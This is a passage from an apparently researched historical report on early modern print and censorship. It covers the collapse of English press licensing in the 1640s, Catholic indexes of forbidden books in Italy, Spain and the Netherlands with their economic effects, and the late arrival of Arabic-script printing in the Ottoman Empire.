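The controls were failing before Parliament abolished the courts that enforced them. In March 1641 a stationer said he had found at least a hundred pamphlets in the house of one seller, Henry Walker. Four of the twenty printers approved in 1637 were also in trouble. Thomas Harper had printed the charges against Laud, and John Dawson admitted printing the orders of a Commons committee. Searchers found copies of a Scottish declaration at John Beale's house, and Bernard Alsop had reprinted a sermon that the government suppressed in 1628. The Lords imprisoned offenders, but possibly for only two nights.

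Official licensers, including two clergymen, went on approving books into 1642. But printers who ignored them had little to fear once Laud, who had overseen the system, was in the Tower. The abolition of Star Chamber and High Commission in July 1641 then left the Company with nowhere to send offenders for serious punishment. By October, illegal printers were openly challenging its right to search. In a petition to the Lords that month, the Company traced its powers to the Lords' own order of March and to custom "ever since Printers were in England". It did not mention the charter, the crown or Star Chamber.

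Printers had both commercial and political reasons to break the rules. *John Hammond and the Explosion of Print in 1641* treats Hammond, a London stationer, as both a businessman and a political actor. For many printers the two motives coincided. Attacks on Laud sold well, and few people in power wanted to defend him. One pamphlet of 1641, probably from Alsop's press, shows the archbishop sitting down to a dish of human ears.

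### Did print cause the war?

Charles had to call Parliament in 1640 because he had lost to the Scots and could not pay for another campaign. Print did not cause the crown's collapse. The licensing system was still working when he lost, and although pamphlets had helped the Scots justify their resistance, it was their army that took Newcastle. The great surge in pamphlets came later, after the king had lost control of London.

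The collapse of 1640 did not lead immediately to civil war, because hardly anyone in the Parliament that met that November would have fought for Charles. By the summer of 1642 he had an army and the support of much of the nobility, and pamphlets probably contributed to the change. Readers in 1641 could buy lurid reports of naked sectarians, preaching button-makers and massacres in Ireland, some of them invented. Healey thinks many of the stories about religious radicals were meant to be funny but also frightened people and added to a sense that old certainties were collapsing. That fear gave moderates a reason to prefer the king to the reformers in Parliament.

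Early in 1641 Sir Edward Dering, who led a Commons committee on printing, licensed attacks on the bishops. That November he opposed the Grand Remonstrance, protesting that he had never expected the Commons to "remonstrate downward, tell stories to the people". He later joined the royalists.

England therefore counts as fractured in the 1640s. The searches, bans and printed replies show that people on all sides took pamphlets seriously. Pamphlets probably made compromise harder and helped each side win supporters. But London's printers did not start the two rebellions, in Scotland and Ireland, that forced Charles to act.

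### Parliament brings back the licenser

Charles, the Lords and the Commons each tried to control the press, but none had authority that everyone accepted. In January 1642 Charles tried to prosecute those responsible for an edition of his charges against the five members, using his own judges and the royal printer instead of the Stationers' Company. That spring the Lords investigated John Bond, a Cambridge student who had forged a letter from the queen, and he was put in the pillory.

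In June 1643 Parliament passed an ordinance that restored the old system under its own control. In the preamble, reproduced in British History Online's *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* (1911), its members admitted that their earlier orders had had "little or no effect". They complained of presses hidden "in corners", and of Company members who pirated other stationers' best-selling titles in revenge against informers. Every book again needed a licence and an entry in the register, and searchers could break down doors. British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* (1911) lists twelve ministers for works of divinity, with separate licensers for law. According to Mendle, at least two of the twelve had earlier signed a document on the Company's behalf.

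The poet John Milton complained that Parliament's new licensing rules more or less copied the decree of 1637. He published his protest, *Areopagitica*, without a licence in 1644, which shows that the rules worked poorly. Keay (2022), in *The Restless Republic*, puts output in 1648 at more than 2,300 titles. That was little more than half the peak of 1642, but almost four times the average for the 1630s. Mendle argues that the hawkers, unlicensed printers and student hacks of these years did as much as Milton to get the English used to a press with hardly any censorship before publication.

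The monarchy returned in 1660, and in 1662 Parliament passed a Licensing Act modelled on the Star Chamber decree. The Act had to be renewed at intervals, and it lapsed in 1679. Parliament revived it in 1685, and it expired for good in May 1695. Members of the Commons who opposed another renewal complained mostly about the Company's monopoly and the delays and expense the rules caused, rather than defending free speech. New London newspapers appeared within weeks. The government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel, but only after they had published. In 1710 the Statute of Anne created a legal copyright to replace the one that depended on the Company's register.

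### Why 1695 was different

The economists Avner Greif and Jared Rubin argue that the source of a monarch's legitimacy had changed long before the civil war. On their account, a strong legitimating agent persuades more people to obey any ruler, but wants more influence over policy in return. A ruler will accept this demand if their claim to the throne is doubtful, but resent it if their claim is secure.

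The Tudors had a doubtful claim to the throne, since Henry VII had won the crown in battle in 1485. He asked the pope to confirm his title and had the pope's declaration circulated to parish churches. After Henry VIII broke with Rome, he could no longer appeal to the pope, and his own bishops depended on him too much for their approval to mean much, so he turned to Parliament. It had passed about 8 acts a year before 1529 and passed about 31 a year for the rest of his reign, including acts on religion and the succession. Henry declared that these laws rested on Parliament's authority as well as his own.

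The Stuarts, who came to the throne in 1603, had a much better hereditary claim than the Tudors. They believed that kings answered only to God, and saw less reason to share power. But by then most people thought new taxes needed Parliament's consent. In the 1630s Charles I collected "ship money", an old levy for the navy. It may have been legal, since he could cite medieval precedents, but many taxpayers considered it illegitimate.

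Greif and Rubin's evidence is stronger for the sixteenth century than for the seventeenth. New families entered the Commons in the greatest numbers around the Reformation rather than after the civil wars, which fits their view that Parliament gained its importance early. But the rise in acts of Parliament after 1529 also reflects how many laws Henry VIII had to change to leave the Catholic Church. Another of their measures, the delay before a new monarch's coronation, averages under 64 days for the Tudors and 210 for the Stuarts, but the comparison covers fewer than ten monarchs. They comment only briefly on the civil wars themselves.

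Their argument nevertheless helps to explain the calm after 1695. William III and Mary II had taken the throne in 1689, while Mary's father, James II, was still alive. They owed their title to Parliament and, like the Tudors, needed its support. Parliament now met every year, and from 1694 the law required an election at least every three years, so writers who hated the ministers could try to defeat them at the next election. Most of these writers, like the essay critics of the late Ming, wanted influence within the existing system. The main exceptions were the Jacobites, who wanted to restore James's family to the throne. They had their own printers and later took up arms, but they never won over Parliament.

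Douglass North and Barry Weingast put more weight on force, arguing that Parliament's victories over the Stuarts made it dangerous for later kings to break their promises. Greif and Rubin reply that Parliament's victory in the 1640s did not produce a lasting republic, and that the country restored the monarchy in 1660. Money also mattered, since William collected roughly twice as much tax in the 1690s as James had and used it to keep a large army. But the effect of that money is hard to separate from the effect of legitimacy, because Parliament had voted the taxes.

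In the years after 1679, licensing had lapsed and the king and the Commons were again in open conflict. The Commons wanted to exclude the future James II from the succession because he was a Catholic. Both sides published many pamphlets, and the king's supporters warned that 1641 had come again. No civil war followed, so an unlicensed press and a dispute over legitimacy were not enough to start one. Charles II could dissolve Parliament in 1681 and govern without it because he had growing customs revenue and secret payments from Louis XIV and, unlike Charles I in 1641, did not face a Scottish army camped in Newcastle.

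## Italy and Spain: religious unity under Catholic censorship

By 1500 more cities had presses in Italy than in Germany. Venice printed at least half of all books produced in Italy in the sixteenth century, according to *The Roman Inquisition and the Venetian Press, 1540-1605* (Grendler 1977). Yet no large city in Italy or Spain became Protestant. Both had thorough censorship, but Italy's did not become effective until a generation after Luther, so censorship cannot fully explain why.

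### From the list to the printer's shop

An index of forbidden books listed authors and titles that Catholics could not print, sell, own or read. The theologians of Paris issued one in 1544, the University of Louvain in the Netherlands in 1546, and the Portuguese Inquisition in 1547. Paul IV issued the first papal Index in 1559. It banned the complete works of nearly 550 writers, according to EBSCO's *Paul III Establishes the Index of Prohibited Books*. One was the Dutch scholar Erasmus, whom an earlier pope had invited to become a cardinal. Many Catholics ignored this Index after Paul died that August.

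In 1564 Pius IV replaced the Index of banned books with a somewhat milder version and ten general rules. Booksellers could now sell some books once a censor had cut the offending passages, though this could take years. Another rule banned obscene books without defining obscenity. From 1571 a committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, kept the list up to date.

The inquisitions, the courts that tried heresy, enforced censorship, and they worked differently in Venice and Spain. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) describes how Venice put off the pope for decades because it valued its friendship with England and with Germany's Protestant princes. In 1547 Henry VIII died and Charles V defeated the princes, so Venice suddenly needed Catholic allies. It set up a heresy court of three churchmen and three Venetian nobles. The churchmen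 passed sentence, but they needed the nobles' permission to arrest anyone. The government did not enforce the indexes it had commissioned in 1549 and 1554, but it did enforce Paul IV's.

Officials checked imported books at the Venetian customs house, and from 1569 the court could also search shops and warehouses. It confiscated thousands of books in the next two years. The law set fines of 50 to 100 ducats, but the judges usually imposed less, depending on the offence and what the man could afford. Losing stock could cost far more. The printer Giustiniani lost about 24,000 ducats' worth of books when Venice burned the Talmud in 1553. The publisher Bindoni, who had banned books in his warehouse, had to live on bread and water every Friday for a year. Other offenders spent a few days in prison or a year under house arrest. The court heard 101 press cases between 1547 and 1585, an average of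 fewer than three a year.

In Spain the crown controlled nearly every stage of censorship. A law of 1502 required a licence to print or import a book, and in 1554 the crown gave its Royal Council sole power to license printing, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. From 1558 anyone who printed without a licence risked the death penalty. The king chose the head of the Spanish Inquisition, which compiled its own indexes and did not consider itself bound by Rome's. Bridwell Library's *The Spanish Index* describes the Spanish indexes as typically longer and stricter than the Roman ones. In 1601 a Protestant publisher in Saumur, France, mocked the Spanish list of passages to be cut by reprinting it with an essay showing that some of them were harmless, according to the University of Notre Dame.

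### What the indexes did to printing

The number of editions suggests that the censors achieved a good deal, although Robin Vose stresses in his history of the Index (reviewed in the Catholic Herald's *The Index of Prohibited Books*) that their task was impossible once printing took off. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2023) matched 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650, and found that they had written 13.5 per cent of those editions.

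For each index, they took the cities within 500 kilometres of where it appeared and recorded which authors each city printed in each decade. They then compared listed authors with unlisted ones, before and after the index. The method allows for differences in how popular authors were and how much cities printed. The table covers three decades either side of each index. The last column is calculated from rounded figures, so it is only approximate where the numbers are small.

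| Index | Chance that a city printed a given listed author in a decade, before the index | Estimated change, in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 1544 | 6.6% | −1.5 | 23% |
| Louvain 1546 | 6.3% | −1.3 | 21% |
| Portugal 1547 | 0.9% | −0.3 | could be chance |
| Venice 1549 | 5.7% | −1.4 | 25% |
| Spain 1551 | 0.8% | −0.2 | 25% |
| Rome 1559 | 1.5% | −0.5 | 33% (weak evidence) |
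| Antwerp 1569 | 4.1% | −0.4 | could be chance |
| Parma 1580 | 2.6% | −0.6 | 23% |
| Munich 1582 | 3.8% | −0.3 | could be chance |

The effects were mostly larger inside the state that issued the index. The Louvain index cut the chance by 2.5 points from 3.6 in the Netherlands, but by only 1 point from 6.8 elsewhere. Printers also obeyed more in districts where many places were named after saints, which Becker and colleagues treat as a sign of local piety. That measure is rough, since most of the names were centuries old and may simply reflect which regions had Catholic rulers.

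The result for Venice is puzzling, because Comino and colleagues report that the government never enforced the 1549 index. Paul IV's Index cannot be the whole explanation, since a fall already appears in the first decade. But the new heresy court was at work, and the authorities had publicly burned 1,400 books in 1548. Some of the banned authors were also on earlier lists from other cities. The estimates are therefore better read as the effect of the whole crackdown than of any single list.

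Becker and colleagues also find that, in the places where they detect an effect, printers who had published authors before their ban became 30 to 50 per cent less likely to print anything at all. This probably overstates the damage, because these printers were all in business before the index, while the comparison group could include firms that opened later. Ordinary deaths and retirements would therefore produce some of the gap.

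### Was there much to suppress?

Venice's printers worked with hardly any censorship in the 1520s and 1530s, when many German cities adopted the Reformation. They could have supplied Italy with Protestant books if enough people had wanted them. There was some demand. *The Benefit of Christ*, an anonymous devotional book that borrowed from Calvin, appeared in Venice in 1543. Pier Paolo Vergerio, a bishop who later turned Protestant, said it had sold 40,000 copies there. That is hard to believe, since an ordinary edition ran to about a thousand, but the book was clearly popular.

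These readers had no ruler to protect them. The popes were Italian princes, and Italy's leading families supplied many of the cardinals and shared in the Church's income. The king of Spain already had much of what German princes gained by breaking with Rome. He nominated the bishops, taxed the clergy with the pope's consent and controlled the Inquisition. A break with Rome would have risked all this for very little gain.

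Weak demand and early repression are harder to separate in Spain. Spanish presses hardly ever printed the ten leading Protestant authors, even before the index of 1551. Becker and colleagues attribute much of this to the Inquisition, which dated from 1478 and was already pursuing admirers of Erasmus in the 1520s. But they note that Spanish paper was expensive and the printing industry small, so printers also had commercial reasons to avoid Protestant books.

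Foreign presses could still supply Spanish readers with Protestant books. In 1557 inquisitors in Seville caught Julián Hernández, who had smuggled in Protestant books in Spanish that were printed in Geneva. Inquisitors then uncovered groups of Protestants in Seville and Valladolid, including monks, nuns and nobles, and burned dozens of them over the next few years. In 1559 the Inquisition arrested the archbishop of Toledo, the head of the Spanish Church, over a catechism he had published in Antwerp.

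These groups were small, but French Protestants had also been few in the 1540s, and twenty years later they were fighting a civil war. Weak demand and rulers' interests best explain why Italy stayed Catholic until about 1550. After that, censorship and arrests may well have stopped small groups from becoming a movement. In Spain the crown acted so early that nobody can tell how large the demand would have been.

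### The same crown in the Netherlands

Charles V also ruled the Netherlands, seventeen provinces covering most of today's Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. He was their hereditary prince, so he could act there much more freely than in Germany. From 1521 his officials put up posters naming forbidden works. In 1523 they burned two Antwerp friars, the first of Luther's followers to die for their beliefs. The Antwerp authorities beheaded the printer Jacob van Liesvelt in 1545 over the notes in one of his Bibles. A decree of 1550 made printing, selling or owning heretical books punishable by death. By 1566 the courts had executed at least 1,300 people for heresy, far more than Spain put to death for Protestantism.

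The repression reduced local printing of banned authors, as the Louvain figures show. But readers could get books from Emden, where Dutch refugees had set up presses just across the German border. Enforcement was also less centralised than in Spain and depended heavily on town magistrates, who disliked inquisitors overriding their courts and worried about driving away foreign merchants.

In 1566 several hundred nobles, many of them Catholic, petitioned the governor to suspend the heresy laws. She made some concessions, and Calvinists began preaching in the open. That summer crowds smashed religious images in hundreds of churches. Charles's son, Philip II, sent the duke of Alba with about 10,000 soldiers. Alba's special court condemned some 9,000 people and executed more than a thousand. He also tried to impose a permanent sales tax, which angered Catholics and Protestants alike. When rebels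 seized ports in Holland and Zeeland in 1572, many towns were unwilling to fight for the king.

Both sides argued their case in print. Philip outlawed the rebel leader, William of Orange, in 1580, and William published a reply in several languages. The rebel provinces renounced the king in 1581, so the Netherlands count as fractured under this report's definition. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, like many printers in Germany, worked for both sides. He published more than forty editions of an approved Catholic prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. Philip made him supervisor of the provinces' printers, but by 1578 he was also printing for the rebels.

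War, as well as print and belief, decided where the Netherlands split. Antwerp had been a centre of Calvinism, but it surrendered to the Spanish army in 1585. Protestants got four years to convert or leave, and the city lost about half its population. The south became firmly Catholic through conquest and emigration, while the north stayed independent, protected by its rivers and garrisons. Philip's government was at least as harsh in the Netherlands as in Spain, so harshness alone does not explain why Spain held together. In the Netherlands, it faced more Protestants and depended on local nobles and magistrates, many of whom it had alienated.

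### The price of unity

Venetian firms that had published even one book the Church later banned went on to publish less relative to other firms. Comino and colleagues followed 27 family firms that were active both before 1540 and after 1575. Eighteen of them had published such a book between 1520 and 1547. After 1559, these firms each published 6.6 fewer editions a year relative to the others, 49 per cent below the level predicted by comparison with the other firms.

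About half of this gap came from the other firms printing more, so Venice as a whole lost much less than 49 per cent. Banned titles had been only 3.5 per cent of the exposed firms' output, and leaving them out barely changes the result. Contemporary literature in Italian suffered most. Comino and colleagues suggest that a ban damaged a publisher's reputation and left him unsure what the censors would object to next. However, firms with more banned titles did not suffer more. Big publishers were also more likely to have a banned title, so size may explain some of the decline.

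Becker and colleagues studied how censorship affected cities, using the birthplaces and places of death of about 32,000 notable people across 7,495 European towns. A city that doubled its output of forbidden books while printing the same total attracted about 3 per cent more notable newcomers in the following decade. The link was strongest for academics and came from books in everyday languages rather than Latin. Tolerant cities might have attracted both scholars and daring printers, so the books themselves may not have drawn the newcomers. Becker and colleagues also conclude that cities defying the censors grew faster, although many Protestant ports had other reasons to grow.

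The largest estimate of the harm from censorship comes from Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. They counted the publications of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, including every later edition in modern library catalogues. The median per scholar fell from 93 in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749. At first, the censors hit the most widely published authors hardest. Later the gap between censored authors and the rest narrowed, which Blasutto and de la Croix take as a sign that talented people had moved to safer subjects. One example is Michelangelo Ricci, a seventeenth-century Roman who gave up mathematics for canon law.

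To estimate what would have happened without censorship, they built a model with two kinds of book, compliant and "revolutionary". Each generation of authors reads the previous generation's books, keeps the best ideas and adds new ones. Printers then choose which kind to publish. The more revolutionary books there are to learn from, the better the next ones are, and the more printers choose to publish them.

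Without censorship, the share of revolutionary books grows if it starts above one half and shrinks if it starts below. If the Church removes a fraction β of revolutionary books, this tipping point rises to 1/(2 − β). Blasutto and de la Croix estimate β at 18 per cent, which raises the tipping point to about 55 per cent. They estimate that the share was 52 per cent in 1470–1539, so fairly light censorship was enough to turn growth into decline. By 1680–1749 the share had fallen to 29 per cent, whereas without censorship it would have risen to 62 per cent.

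Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher in 1680–1749, or between 27 and 59 per cent higher under other assumptions. For the real Italian average, 43 per cent means about 130 publications per scholar instead of 30, slightly more than in Britain. About half of the effect comes from the shift to compliant work and half from the loss of the books themselves. If Italian incomes had not fallen by 20 per cent, the gain would have been only 12 per cent. Blasutto and de la Croix do not give censorship a percentage share of the decline, but in their model, output would have risen without it, so censorship accounts for more than the entire fall.

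Blasutto and de la Croix cannot observe the share of revolutionary books directly, so they infer it by fitting their model to the share of authors the Church censored and to the number of publications. If the share of revolutionary books had started at 56 per cent instead of 52, the same censorship would have slowed its growth without reversing it. The main estimate accounts for war and lost trade only through their effect on income.

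Comparisons with other countries give the argument some support. Between 1540–1609 and 1680–1749, the median number of publications per scholar fell by 63 per cent in Italy but hardly changed in Britain. In Spain and Portugal, where the inquisitions were strongest, it fell from 33 to 6. It also fell by 29 per cent in France, which was Catholic but never accepted the Roman Index, so the censors may not have caused all of Italy's decline.

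## The Ottoman Empire: late and limited printing in Arabic script

Unlike Italy and Spain, where censors had a busy printing trade to control, the Ottoman Empire had hardly any printing in Arabic script, which its literate Muslim subjects read. Ottoman Turkish, the language of government, was written in this script, as were Persian and Arabic. No Muslim in the empire ran a printing press until the 1720s. Historians long blamed two sultans who supposedly banned printing on pain of death, in 1485 and 1515, but nobody has found either ban. A group of economists has worked out why a sultan might have wanted one.

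### Presses in other scripts

Printing reached Istanbul in 1493, when the brothers David and Samuel ben Nahmias, Jews whom Spain had expelled the year before, opened a Hebrew press. In 1567 Abgar of Tokat, an Armenian who had gone to Venice to learn the trade, set up a press in an Istanbul church and printed six books in two years. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, knows of no document that required such printers to get the sultan's permission, and thinks they probably worked without it.

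The government acted against presses when somebody complained. In 1627 a Greek monk, Nicodemus Metaxas, began printing in Istanbul with the support of the Orthodox patriarch, who had written a treatise against the Jesuits. The Jesuits and the French embassy persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam, and in January 1628 the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, destroyed the press. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press that was printing for Catholic missionaries, probably after the established Armenian Church objected. The officials inspected the other Armenian presses but did not close them.

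Printed books in Arabic script came from abroad. In 1588, after local Muslims had seized the stock of two European merchants, Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect the trade. But few people wanted to buy them. The Medici press in Rome printed a handsome Arabic edition of Avicenna's medical textbook in 1593. In Istanbul in the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a copy sit unsold in a bookseller's shop, although it cost much less than a manuscript. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 copies of the Avicenna, 1,129 of an Arabic geography and 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid.

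A few Christians also printed in Arabic inside the empire. The best known is Athanasios Dabbās, a bishop who ran a press in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711.

### Müteferrika's sixteen titles

İbrahim Müteferrika came from Kolozsvár in Transylvania, now Cluj in Romania, and seems to have trained there as a Protestant minister. According to one account, Ottoman soldiers enslaved him in the 1690s, though some historians think he joined the Ottomans willingly. He converted to Islam and became an Ottoman diplomat. By 1719 he had printed a map of the Sea of Marmara. His partner, Said Efendi, had visited Paris with an Ottoman embassy in 1720–21, when Ahmed III's court was at peace with its European rivals and curious about France.

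In about 1726 Müteferrika applied to the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, for permission to print 500 copies of an Arabic–Turkish dictionary. According to Sabev's *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)*, Müteferrika said in the application that he had been trying to print for eight years, with the help of a Jewish printer named Jonah. The grand mufti, the empire's highest religious official, approved the project in a legal opinion. The sultan's decree followed in July 1727, but it excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the interpretation of the Qur'an and the sayings of the Prophet. Three judges and the head of a dervish lodge were to check the texts for errors.

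The dictionary came out in 1729, and fifteen more titles followed by 1742. Sabev discovered the April 1747 inventory of Müteferrika's estate, which lists the remaining copies.

| Book | Date | Copies printed | Unsold in 1747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Turkish dictionary | 1729 | 500 | 1 |
| Turkish grammar for French speakers | 1730 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Naima's history of the empire | 1734 | 500 | 112 |
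| Five works of history and geography, listed together | 1729–30 | 3,700 | 1,114 |
| Three short books, on government, magnetism and the wars in Bosnia | 1732–41 | about 1,500 | 240 |
| Chronological tables | 1733 | 500 | 226 |
| History of the caliphs | 1730 | 500 | 235 |
| Geography of the world | 1732 | 500 | 249 |
| Raşid's history, with a sequel | 1741 | about 500 | 306 |
| Persian–Turkish dictionary | 1742 | about 500 | 409 |

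Müteferrika sold about 70 per cent of roughly 9,700 copies, if three late titles had the usual run of 500, as Sabev assumes. Sabev argues that this was no failure, since early European printers produced similar runs and many went bankrupt after a book or two. But the business was very small, selling around 400 copies a year in the capital of a huge empire. The books also cost far more than manuscripts, according to the historian Osman Ersoy, and Müteferrika had to halve some of his prices.

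Sabev also went through the estates of Istanbul's tax-exempt official class between 1724 and 1748. He found 335 people who had left more than three books, but only sixteen estates with anything from Müteferrika's press. The owners were mostly army officers, officials and religious scholars.

In the few decades after Müteferrika died, the press printed only one book, a second edition of the dictionary, in the 1750s. Regular printing resumed only in 1784. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

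### The ruler's sums

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that the sultans kept out printing in Arabic script because it threatened the ulema, the scholars of Islamic law who made the sultans' rule legitimate. The ulema served as teachers, judges and jurists. The sultan chose their head and paid their salaries, and in return they named him in the Friday sermon and taught that Muslims owed him obedience and taxes. Their rulings could also raise his revenue directly. Ebu's-su'ud, the grand mufti under Süleyman I, ruled that a tithe could lawfully be as much as half the crop, rather than a tenth.

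The ulema's authority depended on their control of learning. A student who wanted to teach a text first had to read it aloud to a master and convince the master that he understood it. With cheap books, people could study without a master, and might then take less notice of what the masters told them about the sultan.

Coşgel and colleagues model this with a ruler who wants as much revenue as possible. The economy produces a surplus S₀, and the official tax rate is t. Evasion, corruption and collection costs waste a share δ of the tax, so the ruler receives a fraction β₀ = (1 − δ)t of the surplus. If the official rate is 20 per cent and half of the tax is lost, β₀ is 10 per cent. Legitimacy reduces δ, because people who accept a ruler's right to tax them hide less from his collectors.

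Now a new technology arrives. Let θ stand for how much use of it the ruler permits, from 1, which means none, up to θ*, the use that makes the economy as productive as possible. The surplus grows in proportion to θ, to S₀θ. The ruler's share of it becomes β₀e^(γθ), where γ measures what the technology does to his legitimacy. A positive γ means that it helps him and a negative γ that it harms him. His revenue is the product of the two:

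R(θ) = β₀S₀ · θe^(γθ)

To see whether he gains by permitting a little more, differentiate with respect to θ:

dR/dθ = β₀S₀ · e^(γθ)(1 + γθ)

Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so revenue rises with θ only while 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is above −1/θ*, revenue rises all the way to θ*, and the ruler does best by allowing the technology freely. If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue rises until θ reaches −1/γ and then falls, so he limits the technology at that level. If γ is −1 or lower, any use of the technology lowers his revenue, so he suppresses it.

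If a technology could double the surplus, θ* = 2 and the dividing lines are at −0.5 and −1. Revenue without the technology is 100 in each row of the table.

| γ | No use (θ = 1) | Limited use (θ = 1.43) | Full use (θ = 2) | The ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 100 | 126 | 148 | Allow it freely |
| −0.7 | 100 | 106 | 99 | Limit it to 1/0.7 = 1.43 |
| −1.2 | 100 | 85 | 60 | Suppress it |

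Revenues can be compared only within a row, because revenue at θ = 1 in Coşgel and colleagues' formula is β₀S₀e^γ, so a different γ changes the ruler's income even before any printing. That makes no economic sense, but it does not affect his choice for any given γ.

In the middle row, full use of the technology doubles the country's surplus but leaves the ruler slightly poorer than without it, because his share of the surplus has halved. A technology can therefore hurt a ruler even when it greatly benefits his subjects.

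The ruler also has to pay for enforcement. Coşgel and colleagues point out that banning a typeface is cheaper than banning particular titles, since a customs officer can recognise Arabic letters without reading the book. This would explain why Jews and Armenians could print while Muslims could not. The different treatment also makes sense politically. Around 1520–30, about 60 per cent of households outside Istanbul were Muslim. The ulema did nothing for the sultan's standing among the rest, so a Hebrew or Armenian press could not weaken it there.

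They place European kings in the top or middle row, arguing that the Church had lost much of its power to legitimate rulers by the late thirteenth century, when universities were breaking its monopoly on learning. This is hard to accept for France, whose king still relied heavily on the Church's endorsement. But enforcement was indeed harder in Europe, as Francis I found with Neuchâtel.

### Guns and local notables

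Coşgel and colleagues test the model on gunpowder. The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and the Janissaries were using them within a few decades. By the middle of the sixteenth century most Janissaries carried them. Guns helped the Ottomans win territory to tax and made soldiers better at collecting the taxes. In 1603–04 nearly two-thirds of those who bought the right to collect a tax had a military background. In the model's terms γ was positive, so the sultan had reason to want more guns. He was less keen on guns outside his control. The provincial cavalry got firearms late, partly because early ones were awkward to use on horseback and partly because the government feared that weapons would spread through the countryside.

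The Ottomans' adoption of guns refutes the idea that they disliked new technology in general. It is weaker evidence for the model, because the sultan was a large and eager buyer of guns, while a printer had to find several hundred private customers for each book.

The model also requires that something had changed by 1727, and Coşgel and colleagues point to two developments. First, a few families had taken over the top religious posts. Twelve of the 42 grand muftis of the seventeenth century came from five families, and half of the 58 appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven. Poorly rewarded clerics in the provinces resented these families, and the reputation of the ulema as a whole suffered. Second, the sultans were relying more on local notables, the *ayan*, who collected taxes, hunted bandits and represented their districts. From the 1680s the government recognised one in each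 district. A notable's influence came from his land, family and services to his neighbours, so cheap books did not threaten it. As the sultan came to need the ulema less, γ moved closer to zero and a limited press became worth allowing.

This is possible, but the evidence shows who held religious offices and gives little indication of whether taxpayers still listened to the officeholders. Ahmed III evidently thought the ulema mattered, since he took care to get the grand mufti's approval and put judges in charge of proofreading. In 1730 a revolt in Istanbul overthrew him and killed his grand vizier. Müteferrika kept printing under the new sultan, which suggests that his press had not caused much offence.

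### Looking for the ban

*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traced the claim that sultans had banned printing through successive authors. According to Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz, the claim went back to a French book of 1584. Its author, André Thevet, wrote that Bayezid II and Selim I had forbidden printed books on pain of death, but gave no evidence. Thevet had travelled in the Near East without knowing Arabic, and he was sued over his account of another journey by the man who had really written it. In the late eighteenth century, an official at the French royal library cited manuscript notes as evidence for the order of 1515, but nobody has identified them, and Schwartz suspected that they too were based on Thevet.

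Historians kept repeating the story because it suited both Europeans, who took it as proof of Eastern backwardness, and nineteenth-century Ottoman writers, who wanted to present printing as the start of a modern age. In the twentieth century, the historian Bernard Lewis gave it wide authority.

Schwartz found evidence of only two early decrees by sultans about printing, Murad III's 1588 order protecting the booksellers and Müteferrika's permit, and both helped the trade. She also found an early account by Count Marsigli, an Italian who had lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner of war and spoke their language. He wrote that the Turks did not print, but not because anyone had prohibited it.

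Coşgel and colleagues knew that the edict was doubtful, and they cite a Turkish scholar who pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553. But if no edicts survive from those years, the absence of this one proves little. They argue that there must have been some severe restriction anyway, because the permit of 1727 described printing as a bride who would be "unveiled" and never hidden again, and because nobody had printed Muslim books in the empire before. But the image of the bride would suit any novelty, and Müteferrika reproduced the permit in his first book to promote his press. The lack of earlier books can't prove that there was a ban, because it is what the ban is supposed to explain.

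Travellers and printers provide better evidence of a restriction. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, reported long before Thevet's book that the city's Jewish printers were not allowed to use Arabic type. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who hoped to revive Hebrew printing in the city, wrote that nobody there printed in Arabic type "because the Turks do not want it". He planned to print his Arabic text in Hebrew letters instead. His account carries some weight because he was making a business decision.

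There was therefore quite likely a local understanding that non-Muslims should not print in Arabic script. It would have been much weaker than a death penalty, and by the end of the seventeenth century it was not absolute. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?*, a December 2025 article, presents tax receipts in Arabic script printed from woodblocks in the 1690s, possibly for the government or possibly to defraud it. Dabbās was printing in Aleppo by 1706, and Müteferrika experimented for eight years before he had a permit, suffering nothing worse than delay.

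The supposed dates of the bans also fit poorly with the argument about legitimacy. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans feared a repeat of what print had done to the Catholic Church, but Luther's quarrel with the Church began in 1517, two years after the supposed second ban.

### Readers, copyists and joined letters

Without a ban to account for the delay, the simplest explanation is that too few people wanted printed books. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 per cent as late as 1800, against 10 to 30 per cent in western Europe in the sixteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues reply that there would have been plenty of buyers for the Qur'an, as there were for Bibles in Europe, and that literacy was low partly because books were scarce. They may be right about literacy, but the Qur'an was an especially bad book to start with because its text had to be perfect. The first printed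 edition, made in Venice in the 1530s, was full of mistakes.

Manuscripts also served existing readers well. Istanbul had many professional copyists, and students could use the libraries of religious foundations. Marsigli thought the Turks avoided printing to protect the copyists' livelihoods. The permit of 1727 did protect them, because it excluded religious books, their main business. But the Italian scholar Giambattista Toderini, who lived in Istanbul in the 1780s, thought Müteferrika's press stopped because it had lost the one man who kept it going, not because of the copyists, with whom it never competed.

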